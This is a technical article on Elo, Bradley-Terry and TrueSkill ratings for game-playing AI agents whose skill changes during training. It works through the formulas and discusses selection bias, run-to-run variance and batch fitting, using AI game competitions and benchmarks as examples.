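# Elo, TrueSkill and the rating of learning agents whose opponents keep changing

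## What a skill rating measures and what it assumes

A skill rating is a number estimated from a player's game results, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, developed the best-known system for the United States Chess Federation. The federation adopted it in 1960, the World Chess Federation followed in 1970, and versions of it now cover football, tennis and many online games. AI researchers borrowed it to rank game-playing programs and to check whether a program improves as it trains. Elo designed the system for people, whose strength usually changes over months or years. A program in training can change by more than that in an afternoon, sometimes while the games used to rate it are still being played.

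### From a table of wins to a hidden skill

Ratings start from paired comparisons, each a record of which of two players won a game. Suppose A, B and C have each played 30 games against each of the others. Each row below gives one player's wins against the player named in each column.

| | A | B | C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| B | 10 | – | 20 | 30 |
| C | 6 | 10 | – | 16 |

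Counting wins ranks these three only because they have all played each other equally often. A player who faces only weak opponents can also win often. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, adds that a player's form varies between events, and that one may want to compare players who have never met.

The way around this is to assume that each player has a hidden skill, a single number that can't be observed directly, and that a result depends on the gap between two players' skills plus chance. We can then compare two players using their results against a common opponent. In the table, A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1. If odds multiply along the chain, A should beat C at 4 to 1, or 24 games in 30, which matches the table. These numbers were invented to match exactly, which real ones don't. The rule would still give a forecast if A and C had never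 met.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, credit I. J. Good with proposing this multiplication rule in 1955, and show that it leads to one particular formula. Give each player a positive strength π. Then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\lambda_A - \lambda_B)}}, \qquad \lambda = \ln \pi .$$

Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce the whole table. This is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of A beating B is a logistic function (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) of the difference between their skills λ. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, rediscovering what Ernst Zermelo had worked out for chess in the 1920s. Hamilton and his co-authors collect derivations of the model, of which the easiest to picture is a race. Two teams score at random moments, at steady rates π<sub>A</sub>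 and π<sub>B</sub>, and the first to score wins. The chance that A scores first equals the fraction above.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had started from a bell curve instead, in 1927. On his account a player performs at a slightly different level each time, scattered around the skill *s* with standard deviation β (the performance noise), and whoever performs better on the day wins. The difference between two such performances follows a bell curve too, with standard deviation √2 β, so

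$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\beta}\right),$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, present this as the key idea behind Elo's system, and build their own rating system on the same curve.

The choice of curve makes little difference when two ratings are close, but a large one when they are far apart. Elo set the performance noise at 200 points. With a gap of 160 points, the bell curve then gives the stronger player a 71.4 per cent chance of winning, and the logistic curve on the usual Elo scale gives 71.5 per cent. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit similarly. At a gap of 800 points, however, the weaker player wins about one game in 430 under the bell curve and one in 101 under the logistic. A table that compares a trained agent with its own earliest versions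 can contain many gaps that size, so the choice deserves some thought there.

### The Elo formula and its update

Elo began with Thurstone's bell curve, and most versions in use today have the logistic one. Holý and Černý (2026), in *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports*, put the switch down to easier computation, while Herbrich and colleagues mention the argument that the logistic fits chess results better. In that form, player A's expected score against B is

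$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}} .$$

A win scores 1, a loss 0 and a draw one half, so without draws the expected score is the chance of winning. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, with R = 400 log₁₀ π plus any constant. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and each doubling of the odds adds about 120 points to the gap. If B is rated 1500, the table above implies ratings of 1620 for A and 1380 for C.

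After a game, the system moves A's rating in proportion to the surprise:

$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A),$$

where S<sub>A</sub> is the actual score. The K-factor is the largest number of points a rating can move after one game. Chess bodies often use 16 for advanced players and 32 for weaker or provisional ones.

Suppose K = 32 and B, rated 1500, beats A, rated 1620. A's expected score was 0.666 and its actual score was 0, so A loses 32 × 0.666 = 21.3 points and falls to 1598.7, while B gains the same amount and rises to 1521.3. The gap shrinks from 120 points to 77, and A's expected score in their next game falls to 0.610. If A had won, it would have gained only 10.7 points, and B would have lost the same amount.

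If A really wins two games in three, it gains 10.7 points twice as often as it loses 21.3, so its average change is zero. If A is weaker than 1620, it loses more often and its rating drifts down. Holý and Černý prove that the expected update points towards the true skill whenever the other players' ratings are correct. That condition is hard to meet when all the players are new or all are changing.

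Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, distinguishes two ways of reading the update. Practitioners see a feedback rule that raises a player's rating when the player does better than expected and lowers it when the player does worse, which requires no probability theory. A statistician starts from the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the observed results. For one win-or-loss game, the log-likelihood is S<sub>A</sub> ln E<sub>A</sub> + (1 − S<sub>A</sub>) ln(1 − E<sub>A</sub>), and its slope with respect to R<sub>A</sub> is (ln 10/400)(S<sub>A</sub> − E<sub>A</sub>). Each Elo update is therefore a small step in the direction that increases the likelihood. The two readings coincide exactly only for the logistic curve. The statistician's reading also shows, as the feedback rule does not, that the current ratings are estimates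 and carry error from the luck of recent games.

### Only differences mean anything

Both formulas use the ratings only through the difference R<sub>A</sub> − R<sub>B</sub>. If every rating rose by 1,000 points, A at 2620 would still lead B at 2500 by 120, with the same forecast and the same 21.3 points at stake. The starting value (1200 in some systems, 1500 in others) is a convention, and so is the 400. Elo classed his scale with the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales, on which differences have a meaning but the zero is arbitrary. Anyone who computes all the ratings at once therefore has to add a constraint that fixes their overall level. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) covers the usual options, such as making the skills sum to zero or holding one player's skill at zero.

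A rating therefore cannot show progress that everyone shares. This seems to have happened in chess. In *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) examined 3.9 million classical games from 2015 to 2023. Draws, which are more common among strong players, rose from about 24 per cent of games before the Covid interruption to about 28 per cent after it, while the median rating fell slightly, from 1951 to 1928. After the interruption, players rated 2000 drew about as often as players rated 2144 had before it, and players rated 1700 drew about as often as players rated 1906 had.

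The economists suggest that the cause was the arrival in late 2020 of free chess engines with neural networks, which people at every level could use to prepare. They had no data on moves or preparation, so they could only infer this from the timing. Whatever the cause, if every player gains the same amount of strength, the differences between players stay the same and the gain doesn't change anyone's rating. In chess, the share of draws can still reveal the improvement. Go has almost no draws, so a shared improvement there may leave no trace in the results.

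Suppose a closed group of AI agents train against one another and all have the same K-factor. The winner of each game gains exactly as many points as the loser loses, so the group's average Elo rating stays at its starting value even as the agents improve from random moves to expert play.

### Agents that learn

In this field, an agent is a program that takes in the state of a game and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses, now usually a neural network with many numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the most common training method for games, the agent plays and receives a reward for winning, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make rewarded choices more likely. A learning agent is one whose training is still running. The learner is the process that produces the agent's successive versions. It can be a training algorithm, but an AI that repeatedly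 rewrites a game-playing program also counts.

A frozen version (also "checkpoint" or "snapshot") of an agent is a saved copy that no longer learns. In self-play, an agent trains on games against itself or its earlier versions, with frozen versions as opponents. *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization* (2023) describes the basic routine, which updates one agent while keeping the others fixed, saves that agent's policy at intervals, and then loads the latest copy into the others.

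When an agent trains only against its newest copy, its opponent changes whenever it does. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) demonstrates this drawback on Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match and the other if they differ. Self-play against the latest agent never settles in this game but swings back and forth. An agent can evidently keep changing without improving, which is one reason to measure its skill instead of inferring it from hours of training.

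A common remedy is to keep a stock of old versions of the agent. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), the opponent in each new game is a frozen version from this stock. The newest version is chosen with a set probability, and otherwise one of the rest is chosen with equal probability. If the set probability were one half and the stock held eleven versions, each of the ten older ones would appear in 5 per cent of games.

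"Population" usually means several agents that train in parallel from different random starts and play against one another's latest versions. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the word more broadly for any collection of policies that supplies training opponents, including policies that no longer change. The opponent pool, the set of players whose games determine a rating, differs from a population in either sense because an agent may train against one set of opponents and be rated against another.

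### Four assumptions

A rating assumes that skill stays fixed, or changes slowly, over the games used to compute it. Elo held that at any point in a career a player performs around some average level, and it seems fair to treat that level as stable for an adult chess player over one season. But a learning agent might win 10 of its first 50 games against a fixed opponent and, after more training, 40 of the next 50. Its pooled record of 50 wins and 50 losses would rate it equal to the opponent, although it played about 240 points below the opponent's level in the first 50 games and about 240 points above it in the next 50. The pooled rating would therefore be wrong for both versions of the agent.

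The model also assumes that one number per player is enough. Ten players form 45 pairs, each with its own win rate, and the model must account for all 45 with nine independent rating differences. Holý and Černý note that the results can test this assumption. It may fail for agents trained by self-play, which *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as notorious for producing agents that overfit to a single opponent and forget how to beat past versions. Such an agent may beat its immediate predecessor but lose to an older version that the predecessor beats, a non-transitive result that one rating per agent cannot reproduce.

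Skill ratings also assume that playing a game doesn't change a player's skill, which is only roughly true of people. *Steady states of an Elo-type rating model for players of varying strength* (2022) extends Elo's model so that both players learn from each game, the weaker one more, and a win or a loss changes confidence. A learning agent may play a game solely to learn from it. The result is used to update both its rating and its network, so the new rating describes a player that has already changed.

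Finally, enough games must link all the players. In 1957 L. R. Ford gave the exact condition for the Bradley–Terry model, which is that however the players are split into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. If two groups have never played each other, adding 500 points to everyone in one group doesn't change the fit to any recorded game. Games between the groups aren't enough if one group won them all, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out. If a late version of an agent has won all of its 100 games against early versions, a higher rating always makes that record more probable, so its best-fitting rating is infinite. Agents that improve quickly often produce such records, and versions from distant stages of training may never play each other. The game-by-game Elo update doesn't reveal either problem, because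 it always returns a finite number. In these cases the size of the rating gap depends on the starting values, the K-factor and how many games someone happened to run.

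## Choosing what to rate: a frozen version, a training run or the learner

A training run produces many frozen versions of an agent, so "the agent is rated 1800" is ambiguous. The rating may belong to one version, to a leaderboard name whose underlying version changes, or to the learner that produced the versions. These three ratings can differ by hundreds of points because they come from different games and measure different things.

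The rating of a frozen version measures how well one exact program plays. Its skill can't change, so every extra game improves the estimate, and other people can repeat the measurement later or use the version as an opponent for new agents. This is the right unit for anyone who intends to use the program, or who wants to plot progress by rating copies saved at intervals. The version has to include every setting that affects play. A language model's temperature controls how randomly it chooses words, so the same network at two temperatures is two players. The drawback is that a run with 50 saved versions needs enough games for 50 ratings, and even accurate ratings don't show what the next run would produce.

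A rating attached to an entry's name shows roughly how the entry has been doing lately. It suits an open ladder, where developers replace their agent often and want the rating to respond quickly to each change. Results from earlier versions still help after a small change but mislead after a large one, as they do when one rating covers a whole training run.

A learner's rating measures how strong the versions it produces tend to be, which matters to someone choosing a training method. The learner itself never plays, so we can only rate it through those versions. We have to decide in advance how to pick a version from each run, such as taking the last one or the one that did best on a separate set of games. We also have to describe the learner fully. If an AI writes the game-playing program, the learner includes the model, the software it uses to edit files, the number of practice games and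 the opponents.

Learners can also differ in how well they start and how fast they improve. *CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) had AI systems write programs for chess, bridge, poker and Gomoku (five in a row), then revise them in each of the next three rounds after studying the game logs and their rivals' code. The study scored the first versions against one another, and measured improvement as the slope of a line fitted to each system's round-by-round results against all the versions from all the rounds. The two measures were only weakly related. In Gomoku, Qwen3-Coder's first version scored 0.85 out of 1, but its results then fell by 0.196 per round, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's first version scored 0.25 and its results rose by 0.156 per round. Someone who rated only first versions would choose Qwen3-Coder, which may be the wrong choice for a project with time for revisions.

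### An open ladder, then a frozen final

A competition can rate different units at different stages. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition held for the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference. Seventy-six teams submitted 944 agents, most of them built on language models, to play four text games. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide troops among battlefields. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Codenames is a team game of one-word clues, and in Secret Mafia a hidden minority tries to eliminate the other players. The organisers rated all entrants with TrueSkill.

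The first stage, from July to early October 2025, was an open ladder on which teams could test, adjust and redeploy their agents at any time. To qualify for the final, an agent had to play at least 15 games of Secret Mafia, or 10 of each of the other three games, in the last two weeks. For the second stage, in October and November, the organisers froze the leading teams' submissions, reset all ratings and raised the minimum to 50 games of Secret Mafia and 30 of each of the others.

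The reset removed inflated ratings as well as the results of outdated versions. During the first stage, the organisers had kept some weak baseline agents online so that nobody had to wait for an opponent, and some entrants had inflated their ratings by beating these agents repeatedly. In the final, the organisers matched submitted agents mainly with one another and held the baselines' ratings fixed (a later section covers such fixed players, called anchors).

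Wang and colleagues give tables of ranks only for the final, so the tables don't show how much the order changed between the stages, though someone could work this out from the games they have released for both. They do report that the share of games with at least one invalid action fell from 85 to 39 per cent in Codenames, from 78 to 50 per cent in Secret Mafia and from 17 to 9 per cent in Colonel Blotto. Part of that fall must come from selection, since only the leading teams reached the final, and the figures don't separate this from real improvement.

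In the final, a single team, In2AI, had seven of the top ten entries in Colonel Blotto's unlimited division (for models of any size). Their names show different training steps and temperatures, and their TrueSkill ratings ranged from 39.8 to 44.5, so "In2AI's rating" could mean any of these.

### When opponents' errors decide the ranking

Freezing the players makes a rating repeatable, but the rating may still measure something other than skill at the game. In Secret Mafia, a player who makes two invalid votes in a row is out, and the others play on. In the division for small models, the top entry made an error in only 4 of its 130 games, but some other player made one in 129 of them. The runner-up made an error in 10 of its 132 games, and some other player made one in 131. In nearly half of these games, an opponent made an error serious enough to count as a forfeit. Games with such an error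 lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual eight to twelve, so most of them ended before there was much to deduce.

The agent in fifth place seems to have caused much of the damage, as it made errors in 111 of its 132 games. The division's table lists seven entries for a game with six seats, so the leaders almost certainly played against it.

Making invalid moves is a real weakness that deserves a low rating, but these errors also give other players undue credit. TrueSkill uses only the result, so a win counts the same whether the winner identified the mafia or benefited from a villager dropping out. Wang and colleagues conclude that this ranking mostly reflects how well agents survived other agents' failures. They suggest treating it as a warning sign in other competitions when more than about 30 per cent of games contain errors and the typical failed game ends before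 half its expected length. They also recommend publishing each player's forfeits and its opponents' forfeits next to the ratings.

A lenient rule can hide errors. The prisoner's dilemma recorded none because the game software replaced every invalid action with "cooperate". The treatment of invalid moves can change the order of a ranking, so anyone who runs one should choose a rule before the first game.

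### Rating an AI that rewrites its program

AAArena, a benchmark from Tsinghua University, rates learners through frozen versions. It uses 12 games from the university's annual programming contest and 1,920 programs that people had written for them (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*). An AI agent reads the rules of a game, writes a program to play it and revises that program after seeing results, but the AI model itself doesn't change.

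Each run has two budgets. The AI may test its program against up to 128 opponents of its choice and study detailed replays of those games. It may also request up to 16 full evaluations, in which the current version plays the whole pool of human programs, between 44 and 323 of them depending on the game. The human programs' ratings never change, so each full evaluation has only one unknown, the rating r̂ of the new version. It solves

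$$\sum_m E(\hat r, r_{j(m)}) + E(\hat r, \bar r) = \sum_m s_m + \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where E is the Elo expected score, r<sub>j(m)</sub> is the rating of the opponent in game m, s<sub>m</sub> is the result (1, ½ or 0) and r̄ is the average rating of the pool. The left side is the total score that a player rated r̂ should expect, and the right side is the total it achieved. The extra term on each side represents one imaginary draw against an average opponent. Without it, a program that won every game would have an infinite rating.

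Suppose a program plays one game against each of 44 opponents, all rated 1500. If it wins 30 and loses 14, the virtual draw lowers its rating by only 3 points, from 1632 to 1629. If it wins all 44, its expected score per game must be 44.5/45, which means odds of 89 to 1 and a rating of 2280. A single loss would lower that to 2085. If it played each opponent twice and won every game, its rating would be 2399. So a rating near the top of the scale depends heavily on one or two results and on the number of games in the evaluation.

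Because every evaluation uses the same opponents, the equation also makes the rating depend only on the total score, so a win over the strongest program counts exactly as much as a win over the weakest. A version with rank 1 is rated at least as high as every human program, but it may still lose to the leading human program when they play each other.

Yang, Liu and colleagues tested seven combinations of a model and the software that lets it edit and run code. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, working through Claude Code, reached rank 1 in six of the 12 games. GPT6-sol and GLM-5.3 did so in four each, Qwen 3.8 in three, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in two each, and LongCat 2.0 in one. No combination reached rank 1 in the other six games, which mostly have longer rules. The other six models worked through OpenAI's Codex, so Opus's lead may be partly due to Claude Code. The models also used very different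 amounts of computation, from 260 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) for GPT6-sol to 1,454 million for Qwen 3.8.

GLM-5.3's run on a game called Dorado shows what can lie behind one of these scores. Each player mines gold, hires and upgrades heroes, and tries to destroy the other's base. The AI's program started at rank 41 in a pool of 323 and finished at rank 2. These were some of the steps that raised its best rating:

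| Full evaluation | Elo rating | Rank | Change to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1782.0 | 36 | Keeps mining, and attacks only a weakened base |
| 8 | 1862.8 | 29 | Stops counting dead miners as present, and spreads out the living ones |
| 9 | 1977.9 | 18 | Avoids sending several heroes to one mine |
| 10 | 2040.1 | 14 | Tracks when each mine is open |
| 11 | 2187.8 | 3 | Concentrates upgrades on two heroes |
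| 16 | 2210.3 | 2 | Counterattacks with one hero, and only after sustained aggression |

Other revisions in the same run made the program worse. A version with four heroes dropped to rank 46, and one that used the Sacrifice ability unconditionally dropped to rank 43, both below the starting point. The AI went back to its best version before trying something else.

All three units appear here. The rating of 2187.8 belongs permanently to the version from evaluation 11. A leaderboard name that followed the latest version would have ranked anywhere from 46th to 2nd, depending on the day. AAArena scores the learner by the highest rating among all the versions evaluated in a run, and for each combination and game it reports the median of three such runs. Keeping the best version makes sense because the AI can then experiment without losing its gains, but it is harder to justify using the score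 that got that version selected as its rating.

### Why the best of 16 scores is too high

Every evaluation includes some luck. The version with the highest score is probably one of the stronger ones, but it probably also had good luck, which raised its score.

Suppose an AI makes 16 revisions that change nothing, so that all 16 versions are equally strong, and suppose the random error in each measured rating follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The largest of 16 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the middle, so the best score overstates the program's strength by about 1.77s. For an Elo rating based on n games, with a chance p of winning each,

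$$s \approx \frac{174}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}} .$$

With 100 games against equal opponents, the standard error s is about 35 points, and the best of 16 scores is about 62 points too high. For a program that wins 90 per cent of its games, s is 58 points and the best score is about 102 points too high. An AI that had learned nothing would therefore appear to have improved.

The excess shrinks when the versions really differ. If their true ratings also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation d, the expected excess is

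$$\frac{1.77\,s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + d^2}} .$$

With s at 35 and d at 100, this comes to about 20 points, so luck can explain very little of the Dorado program's climb from 1782 to 2210. But the last step, from rank 3 to rank 2, rests on a difference of 22.5 points, which could easily be luck if the games contain much randomness.

Two of AAArena's other rules make the problem worse. A run stops as soon as a version reaches rank 1, so one lucky evaluation is enough to secure first place. If a version that doesn't deserve rank 1 has a 5 per cent chance of reaching it in each evaluation, 16 independent attempts give it a 56 per cent chance. A best score also can't fall when the budget grows. Yang, Liu and colleagues tripled the budget for GLM-5.3 on four games. Its best rating rose by 140 points in one game and 50 in another, and stayed the same in the other two. Even without any learning, going from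 16 evaluations to 48 raises the expected maximum from 1.77s to about 2.2s. With s at 35, that is worth roughly 16 points, about a third of the smaller gain.

The same effect arises when a team enters many agents and quotes the highest rating. Of In2AI's seven entries in the Colonel Blotto top ten, the one with the highest rating had played the fewest games (31, against 43 to 95 for the others) and had the largest uncertainty. It may still have been the best of the seven, but a rating based on fewer games is more likely to be high by luck.

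The remedy is simple and usually takes little extra work. Researchers can use the 16 evaluations to choose a version, freeze it, play a new set of games and report only the rating from those. The new games had no part in the choice, so luck is as likely to lower the new rating as to raise it. If the programs and the game involve no chance, the new games need different starting positions or maps, because otherwise they'd only repeat the old results. Replaying the top five versions and quoting the best of the five new scores would bring the bias back on a smaller scale. Some competitions already use a separate final round. According to AIcrowd's *Challenge Summary & Winner Announcement*, entrants in a chess challenge first had to qualify, and a new tournament among the qualifiers then decided the final ranking.

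New games against the same opponents remove the luck but may leave another bias. During an AAArena run, the AI sees its result against every program in the pool and can adjust its program to beat those particular opponents. Yang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't measure performance against unseen opponents. To measure that, they would have to keep some human programs out of development and test against them only at the end.

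### Why comparing learners takes several runs

Playing more games can make the rating of one version as precise as we like, but the same learner, started again, could still produce a much stronger or weaker program. In reinforcement learning, the network's random starting values and the random choices made in early games can make two runs develop differently. An AI that writes code may find a good idea in its second revision or never find it.

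Two results in AAArena suggest how large this variation can be. GLM-5.3 reached 2096.8 and rank 4 on a maze game called Pacman in an experiment that compared ways of choosing opponents. It reached 2703.9 and rank 1 on the same game in an experiment that compared how many opponents to test at once. The settings for these two results appear to be identical: the AI chose its own opponents, tested four at a time, saw full replays and had the same budget. The gap of 607 points is larger than most gaps between models on that game. If both figures are medians of three runs, single runs must vary even more.

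Variation of this kind weakens one of the paper's findings. On a game called Miracle, GLM-5.3 reached rank 15 after studying replays of other programs' games, compared with rank 26 in the main experiment, where it studied its own. Yang, Liu and colleagues suggest that other players' experience can help an AI past a plateau. But in their experiment on replay detail, GLM-5.3 also reached rank 15 on Miracle while studying its own games, so the gap between ranks 26 and 15 may just be variation between sets of runs.

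*CATArena*'s main results have a similar weakness because, for reasons of cost, they come from a single sequence of revisions per system. Fu and colleagues checked the rankings by repeating the first two rounds four times, and describe them as stable. The standard deviation of a system's rank was less than one place in a little over half of the cases, but about two places in some others. It would be 1.7 if six systems were ranked at random, so in the cases where it was about two, one run is almost no evidence of a system's rank in that game.

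The number of runs needed follows from the two sources of error. Suppose the strength of a learner's final version varies between runs with a standard deviation of 100 points, and measuring each version adds an error of 35. The average over R runs then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{100^2 + 35^2}{R}} .$$

With one run, the standard error of a learner's rating is 106 points, and a million more games would only reduce it to 100. With four runs it is 53. When two learners are compared, both ratings have this error, so with three runs each the difference between them has a standard error of about 87 points, and a measured lead of 100 is weak evidence that one learner is better. With ten runs each, the standard error of the difference is 47. For most budgets, it's therefore better to spend money on another run than on more games for existing versions.

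The runs also have to be independent, and counting games or rounds can overstate the evidence. In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) compared eight AI models that write competing programs for six games. In a tournament, two models revise their programs over 15 rounds, and the programs play each other after every revision. Each pair of models played ten tournaments in each game, or 150 rounds. But a program carries over from one round to the next, so a model that starts badly tends to keep losing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71 per cent of its rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. If the results of any two rounds in the same tournament have a correlation of 0.5, 150 rounds carry only as much information as 19 independent ones. Yang, Lieret and colleagues therefore count each tournament as one result and fit Elo ratings to the tournament wins (the next section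 explains such fits).

A summary of several runs should show their spread as well as a typical value. The median is useful as the typical value because one failed run can't ruin it. The best run is a poor summary, although *CodeClash* uses the best of five in a separate test against human-written programs. The best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If two learners have the same average, but one has a standard deviation of 100 points between runs and the other has 20, the first would seem to lead by about 93 points. The best run's rating may interest someone who can do five runs and needs only one good program, but they should still rate that program again on new games.

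## Rating frozen versions from a table of results

When every player is a frozen version, the order of the games doesn't matter. A version is as strong on Friday as it was on Monday, so games from both days are equally good evidence, and there is no reason to update the ratings after each game. It is better to play all the matches, count the wins for each pair, find the ratings that make the whole table most probable, and then estimate how much those ratings could have varied by chance.

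### Fitting all the ratings at once

Let w<sub>ij</sub> be the number of times player i beat player j, and π<sub>i</sub> the strength of player i. If the games are independent, the Bradley–Terry model gives the results the likelihood

$$L = \prod_{i \neq j} \left(\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}\right)^{w_{ij}}, \qquad \ln L = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}\,\bigl[\ln \pi_i - \ln(\pi_i + \pi_j)\bigr].$$

The maximum-likelihood strengths are the ones that make L as large as possible.

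No formula gives the best strengths directly, but Zermelo found a simple calculation that approaches them when repeated. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, writes it as

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} N_{ij}/(\pi_i + \pi_j)},$$

where W<sub>i</sub> is player i's total number of wins and N<sub>ij</sub> is the number of games between i and j. We start with every strength at 1, compute the new strengths, put them back into the formula and continue until they stop changing. At that point, each player's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Hunter shows that every pass increases the likelihood and that the strengths reach the same answer from any starting point, as long as the results link all the players.

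Suppose three versions have played 100 games per pair. A beat B 64 times, B beat C 64 times and A beat C 76 times, so the total wins are 140, 100 and 60. In the first pass, every denominator is 100/2 + 100/2 = 100, which gives strengths of 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6. Converted with R = 400 log₁₀ π and shifted so that C is at zero, the ratings develop like this:

| Pass | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 147 | 89 | 0 |
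| 2 | 183 | 102 | 0 |
| 3 | 193 | 102 | 0 |
| 4 | 197 | 101 | 0 |
| Final | 200 | 100 | 0 |

Zermelo's method can be slow on large tables. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranges the same equation to get a faster update. If p<sub>ij</sub> is the chance of i beating j under the current strengths, it amounts to

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}} = \pi_i \cdot \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,(1 - p_{ij})}{\sum_j w_{ji}\,p_{ij}}.$$

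Updating the players one at a time, this gives 185, 113 and 0 after one pass of the example and 202, 99 and 0 after two. Newman proved that it reaches the same answer as Zermelo's method and found it over a hundred times faster on some data. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) also suggests that it may be more efficient.

### The same games in a different order

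The online Elo update can give very different ratings for the same 300 games when they are processed in a different order. Suppose a file lists the A–B games first, then B–C, then A–C, and within each pair puts the better version's wins before its losses. All three versions start at 1500, and K is 32. We run the update once from the top of the file and once from the bottom.

| Method | A | B | C |
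|---|---|---|---|
| All games fitted together | 1600 | 1500 | 1400 |
| Online Elo, from the top | 1414 | 1408 | 1678 |
| Online Elo, from the bottom | 1952 | 1441 | 1107 |

Processing the file from top to bottom ranks the weakest version first, because the last results processed are C's 24 wins over A. With K at 32, the influence of one game on the rating gap between A and B halves after about eight more games between them, so the early results have almost no effect on the final ratings.

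A database export might sort a file this way by accident. Shuffling the games helps, but the gap between two ratings still varies across shuffles with a standard deviation of roughly 70 points. A smaller K reduces this variation but slows learning. With K at 4, the rating gaps would still be about a fifth smaller than the true gaps after 300 games. The batch fit avoids this trade-off because it uses only the totals.

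### How many games an interval needs

The earlier formula for the standard error, 174/√(n p (1 − p)), also shows how many games a rating needs. After 400 even games, it gives 17.4 points, and the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 times as far on each side, or about 34 points. These are the intervals for one version playing an opponent whose rating we know:

| Games | Wins half | Wins 90 per cent |
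|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±68 | ±113 |
| 400 | ±34 | ±57 |
| 1,600 | ±17 | ±28 |
| 4,600 | ±10 | ±17 |

Halving the width of a rating's confidence interval takes four times as many games. Showing that one checkpoint is 10 points better than another therefore takes thousands of games, and many training curves use fewer than that for each checkpoint.

In a batch fit, games against third parties also help estimate the gap between two players. The 100 games between A and B alone would put A's lead at 100 ± 71 points. Including both versions' games against C narrows the interval to ±59. To compute the interval, we take the matrix of second derivatives of −ln L, which measures how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak, and invert it to get a covariance matrix Σ. The variance of the gap between i and j is then Σ<sub>ii</sub> + Σ<sub>jj</sub> − 2Σ<sub>ij</sub>. The narrower interval is justified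 only if one number per player predicts all the results.

The bootstrap is an alternative that needs no derivatives. We draw a new set of games at random from the recorded ones, with repeats allowed, refit the ratings, and do this several hundred times. The middle 95 per cent of the refitted values for each rating form its interval. Game Arena, a project of Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle in which language models play ten different games, uses 500 such draws. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, report that the intervals for Game Arena's 39 models average 13.8 points from end to end. Those intervals are narrow enough to separate 691 of the 741 pairs of models, but only 11 of the 38 neighbouring pairs in the ranking. Most individual places in the table are therefore uncertain, even though the broad order is clear.

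The bootstrap must resample whole games. In two of Game Arena's games, each side is a team of two copies of the same model. If we counted each team game as four results, one for each pair of opposing players, the average interval would shrink to 12.7 points without any new evidence.

Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, prove a guarantee for the sum of a player's predicted win rates over all opponents, which holds even if the Elo model is wrong. For ten versions, keeping every such sum within 0.5 of its long-run value with 95 per cent confidence takes about 1,520 games per pair, or 68,400 in all. This bound is very cautious, since the typical error with that many games would be less than 0.05, so the intervals above are more useful for planning.

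### Perfect records and missing links

When a version has won every game, Newman's method gives it an infinite strength in one step, which makes the problem obvious. Zermelo's method gradually increases the strength towards infinity, so a program that stops after a fixed number of passes returns an ordinary-looking rating that depends on when it stopped. The bootstrap doesn't help, because any sample drawn from 100 wins contains only wins.

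The usual fix is a prior, an assumption about plausible strengths that we make before seeing the results. Newman assumes that a new player's chance of beating an average player is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This has the same effect as giving every player one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average player. AAArena's imaginary draw has a similar effect with half the weight. Game Arena's scheduler uses a bell curve centred on zero as its prior.

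These choices matter a lot when the record is perfect. For a version that has won 100 games out of 100 against an average opponent of fixed strength, Newman's prior gives a lead of 802 points, one imaginary draw gives 921, and Game Arena's bell curve gives 584. The games alone support only a lower limit of about 607 points, because a perfect record would have less than a 5 per cent chance if the true lead were smaller. A ranking should report that limit or, better, include opponents of intermediate strength that the version sometimes loses to.

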